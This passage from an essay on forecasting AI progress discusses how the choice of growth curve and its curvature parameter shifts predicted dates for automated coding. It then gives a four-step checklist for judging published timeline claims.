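The forecast date still depends heavily on the choice of curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) says that changing d could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. One reader who set d to 1 got 2042. The METR model uses 8 parameters instead of 33, on the grounds that complex models are easier to overfit and harder to understand. In response to similar complaints, the AI Futures Project argues that leaving out important factors would only force forecasters to adjust for them by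 intuition. Both points are fair, but adding detail elsewhere in the model can't make up for not knowing d.

The right value of d may also differ between kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that horizons are growing superexponentially on software tasks whose results are easy to check. On these tasks, AI can keep noticing and fixing its mistakes, so extra length becomes less of an obstacle over time. On many other tasks, poor judgement and unnoticed mistakes still hold AI back. If that is right, a value of d measured on easily checked software tasks would exaggerate how quickly AI is learning to do research.

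### Judging a published claim

1. Identify the scale. Find out what the vertical axis measures, and whether the claim is about the slope or the growth rate. If progress accelerates on one scale and is steady on another, the claimant should explain why the first is the right one.
2. Replace the curve with its closest rivals. Keep the starting point and the current growth rate, change only the curvature, and see how far the forecast moves. If the date moves by years and past data can't distinguish the curves, the choice of curve is producing the result. Then check which curve came closest to data published after the forecast.
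3. Ask where the ceiling comes from. A ceiling that comes only from fitting early data is close to a guess, and a forecast with no ceiling assumes that there is plenty of room. Convert the room into doublings where the scale allows it. With about three doublings left, curvature makes little difference. With ten or more, it can matter more than anything else in the forecast.
4. Find the feedback. The claimant should say what AI is improving, how long each round takes, and what evidence there is that better AI speeds up the next round. Check whether the model counts the same acceleration twice, for example by fitting a curve that already bends upward because of AI's help with research and then adding a research speed-up on top.
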